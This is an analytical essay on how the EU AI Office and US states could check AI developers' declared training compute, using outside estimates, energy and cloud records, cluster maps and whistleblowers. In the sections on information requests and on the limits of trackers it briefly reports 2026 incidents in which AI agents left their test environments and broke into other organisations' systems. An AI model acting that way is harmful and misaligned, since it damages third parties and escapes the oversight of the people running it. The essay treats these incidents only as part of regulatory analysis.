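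The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include compute, parameter count, benchmark results and number of users. Under the annex, estimated training cost, time and energy use can serve as indications of compute. Outside estimates come closest to having legal weight in designation, since the Commission can designate a model without proving that it is above 10^25 FLOP. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

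Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to request information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. When evaluating a model, the Commission can demand access to its weights, its source code and the computers that host it, at every level available to the provider's own staff. Even with this access, the Commission would need the provider's records to determine the training compute, because the weights would show the exact parameter count but not how many tokens the provider trained on.

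As of late October 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Its page on the article, as copied on 25 October, states the duty and links to the guidelines but not to a list. A website that presents "officially designated" models without linking to a Commission publication is therefore not evidence that the list exists. Even publishing only the number of models that providers have notified, without names or compute figures, would give trackers their first independent check on a total.

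### The first information requests

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so the date of 29 August in a legal article on Mondaq must be too late. That date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

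One set of requests was about safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were asked for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright rules. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the duties specific to those models.

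The published accounts mention no question about training compute. But to send the extra questions, the AI Office must already have had a view of which providers had models with systemic risk. It has not said whether that view came from notifications, public estimates or both.

In the autumn the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), published on 9 November, quotes Virkkunen as saying the questions were sent the previous Friday, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says they were sent in October. The Commission received the replies on 24 November,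 according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* (2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Incident reporting does not concern compute, but it shows a weakness of relying on companies' own reports. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. She also told ECO that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A company knows roughly how much compute it has used, so a missing compute notification would be harder to excuse than a missing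 incident report.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

A provider must report a figure that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and only two of the seven estimates in its test were within 30 per cent of the truth. If a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the true total should be between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, whereas a typical error in the same figure estimated from test scores would put the true total near 4.5 × 10^24 or 2.2 × 10^25, and many errors are larger. Outsiders met the 30 per cent standard for Llama 3.1 405B, but only because Meta had published the inputs.

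The estimates are accurate enough to decide which companies to ask. Requests go to companies rather than models, so doubts about individual entries matter much less. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers. Six of these (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) had at least one model with an estimate more than three times the threshold. The other six, which are less certain, were Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection AI, Mistral and Nvidia. The AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August, so six more letters would be little extra work. A company chosen wrongly only has to answer a letter, whereas one that the regulator overlooks may escape the duties altogether. It would therefore also make sense to write to the developers of the 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out.

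An outside estimate can also help justify a formal request for information, although the Commission hardly needs an estimate to make one. According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. That list does not include evidence that the provider has broken the law. Erben and colleagues point out that providers of general-purpose models must already keep technical documentation that includes their training compute, and must show it to the AI Office when asked. The Commission could therefore ask about a closed model even if its estimated training compute were only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate would mainly help explain why the Commission had chosen this company over another.

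Cross-checking a declared figure is harder. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, while an estimate from its test scores is 3 × 10^25. The estimate is 3.3 times the declared figure, but honest providers would quite often face a gap that large. If errors in test-score estimates are log-normal with σ ≈ 0.99, as assumed earlier, one estimate in 20 is more than e^(1.645 × 0.99) ≈ 5.1 times too high. A regulator that accepts one false alarm for every 20 honest providers should therefore investigate only when the estimate is at least 5.1 times the declared figure. The provider's own 30 per cent margin barely changes this result.

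The table shows how often such a check would catch a figure that is too low. The last column uses estimates with Epoch AI's highest confidence grade. These should be right within a factor of three, so the regulator would investigate when the developer's figure and the estimate differ by at least that much.

| The declared figure is too low by a factor of | Chance of an investigation, using test scores | Chance of an investigation, using a top-grade estimate |
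|---|---|---|
| 1 (accurate) | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 17% | 27% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 49% | 78% |
| 10 | 75% | 96% |

A company whose model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the threshold by understating the total by a factor of only 1.6, and the check would usually miss this. The check is better at catching companies that leave out most of a very large run. Estimates based on test scores also seem to be too high, by about 1.4 times in Epoch AI's small test, and correcting for this would bring the rate of false alarms closer to 10 per cent.

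The check does not work for reasoning models. If OpenAI had declared that o1-mini's compute was below the European threshold, a regulator relying on the model's score on one benchmark would have suspected, probably wrongly, that the company was hiding at least 98 per cent of the compute.

Outside estimates are weakest as proof of a breach. Even when a test-score estimate puts a model at five times the threshold, there is about a 5 per cent chance that the model is below it. According to Mondaq, the Commission must also establish that the breach was intentional or negligent. A compute estimate is not evidence of what the provider knew. A provider whose good-faith calculation fell just short of the threshold had no duty to notify.

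The procedure would also expose the estimate to expert criticism. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can see the documents the findings cite, and outside lawyers and technical experts acting for it can see most of the other documents. They would look for cases like GPT-4.5, whose published compute estimate rose about sixfold in a year.

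The Commission could ask the provider for its training records, which would settle how much compute the training used. If the provider ignored the request or gave a misleading answer, the Commission could fine it for that without establishing the total. The implementing act allows interim measures on prima facie evidence, but only in urgent cases, such as a threat of serious harm to health. A high compute figure alone would not show that a case was urgent.

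### The arguments for and against

The best-known argument for outside estimates is that they are independent. In November 2026, the civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission seems to share this concern, at least about testing. It is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

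Outside estimates of compute often depend on what developers disclose. The estimate for Grok-3 relies on what xAI said about its cluster and its earlier models, and the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet relies on Anthropic's remarks about cost. A developer that wanted its model to look small could say little or choose its words carefully. Satellite images and test scores are harder for a developer to control, but estimates based on them have wider ranges.

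Outside estimates also save developers a little work. Epoch AI already tracks more than 3,500 models without requiring anything from developers, but a company has to calculate its compute anyway to budget for a training run, and sending the result to the Commission takes little extra effort. Estimates are more valuable for models that nobody has to report, such as those just below the threshold, which a regulator needs to know about when it reviews the threshold.

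I think the strongest argument for outside estimates is that they can expose companies that fail to report. Under self-reporting, the regulator hears only from companies that come forward. The August requests on training data relied on a similar check, because the AI Office could see from outside which companies had published no summary. Notifications are confidential, but the Commission knows who has sent one and could compare the names with a tracker's list in an afternoon. The comparison would miss models that the tracker does not know about, but it would make it risky for a well-known company not to report a well-known model.

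However, outside estimates get worse as developers disclose less. Epoch AI's August 2026 index lacked figures for the newest flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These gaps matter little for deciding which developers to ask for reports, because all three companies have older models that are clearly above the European threshold. Missing estimates matter more for the smaller models released alongside the flagships.

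Estimates also come late. According to Erben and colleagues, a typical training run takes two to six months. A tracker that learns of a model at its release is therefore at least that far behind a timely notification, and testing before release adds to the delay. Better estimation methods would not help a regulator that wants to prepare before the model exists. A late estimate is still useful against a provider that failed to notify, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine.

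Trackers cannot count models that companies do not release. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests run by the companies or on their behalf, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A list of released models is a poor guide to such work. Better estimates would not close this gap, although evidence about computing clusters and reports from employees can narrow it.

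The last objection is that a company can always dispute an outside estimate. This is serious if the regulator treats the estimate as proof, but much less so if it only uses the estimate as a reason to ask the company, which can end the dispute by producing its records. A regulator can therefore use estimates to find missing reports, but it still needs the reports.

### Other ways to check a provider's figure

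Erben and colleagues examine how a regulator could detect evasion, whether a developer reports too little compute or doesn't report a model at all. Several of their methods use evidence that trackers do not have.

The easiest check is for the provider to calculate a training run's compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the architecture, and for the regulator to compare the results. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance, but figures calculated honestly can differ by a factor of two. If the difference were between two and ten times, the regulator would have reason to ask questions but little proof.

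The regulator can also compare declared compute with energy use, since the technical documentation must include known or estimated energy consumption. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run consumes about 10 gigawatt-hours. A provider that declared 5 × 10^24 FLOP but used 20 gigawatt-hours on H100s would have to explain why it used four times the expected energy. The regulator would need to know the type of chip, because newer ones do more work with the same energy.

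These comparisons are good at finding mistakes and careless omissions, but they cannot expose a consistent set of invented numbers, because every figure comes from the provider. The regulator therefore needs at least one source that the provider does not control.

Cloud companies could be a source of evidence, because they already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. But about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as the cloud company. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to support their own figures. They also discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do under money-laundering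 rules, which would help find developers that had reported nothing.

A map of large clusters would serve the same purpose. Regulators could compile one from company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use. The revoked American executive order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A company could reach the European threshold in a month with a cluster a tenth that size, so a European map would have to include many more, much smaller clusters. A map would show only which companies could have trained a large model, so it would mainly help narrow the search for unreported runs, especially by companies that stay off the leaderboards.

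Unlike these methods, whistleblowers can provide direct knowledge of a false figure or a secret training run. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has a secure reporting tool that people who work with providers can use. Erben and colleagues also want employees of cloud companies to be able to report safely. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have their own channel for complaints. Regulators cannot count on whistleblowing, because it depends on someone deciding to come forward. When someone does, an outside estimate could help a regulator judge whether the claim is plausible.

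Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Judging by the evidence about test scores, this check would mostly flag efficient, distilled and reasoning models, so it would need support from another method. The most ambitious proposal is for chips to log their own activity and for inspectors to read the logs. This could expose both kinds of evasion, but the technology does not exist yet and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world.

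### How American states would find out

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations, but unlike the EU, none of them requires developers to report a model when they learn it will cross the threshold. The table compares what each authority would learn from a developer that obeys the rules.

| Authority | How it would learn of the model | When | Is the compute figure included? |
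|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (above 10^25) | The provider's notification | Within two weeks of the provider knowing, usually before training | Yes |
| California | The transparency report that the developer publishes | When the developer releases the model | No |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | The transparency report, and a disclosure statement from large developers that identifies the company but not the model | At release for the report | No |
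| Illinois, with statements from 1 January 2027 and audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | At release for the report; later for the audit | No, but an auditor might see it |

In all three states, the developer first decides for itself whether its model is above the threshold. If it decides that the model is not, it publishes no frontier model report, and the state has no figure to check and no sign that it should ask for one. Outside estimates are therefore needed more in the states than in the EU, but they are scarcer at the 10^26 level. In August 2026, only three models had current published estimates above that level, all made by xAI or OpenAI.

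The states can partly make up for this because their heavier duties depend on the company, and one model above 10^26 is enough for those duties to apply to a developer with sufficient revenue. A state therefore needs only one convincing estimate per company, and errors for the company's other models matter less. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3 is well supported. Its only estimate above the threshold for an Anthropic model was a speculative one for Claude Opus 4, and the error range for speculative estimates implies about a 58 per cent chance that the model was over. The rough estimate for Mythos makes it much more likely that Anthropic has a model above the threshold, although that estimate comes from a forum discussion.

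That is enough for a state official to write to a company, but probably not enough to penalise one that denies having crossed the threshold. The official would then need the company's records. Illinois may have the best chance of seeing them without a dispute, because an independent auditor will examine each large developer every year from 2028. The audits will help with this question only if auditors also check whether the company has classified its models correctly. They will not cover a company that wrongly claims to have no frontier model, because it would not hire an auditor.
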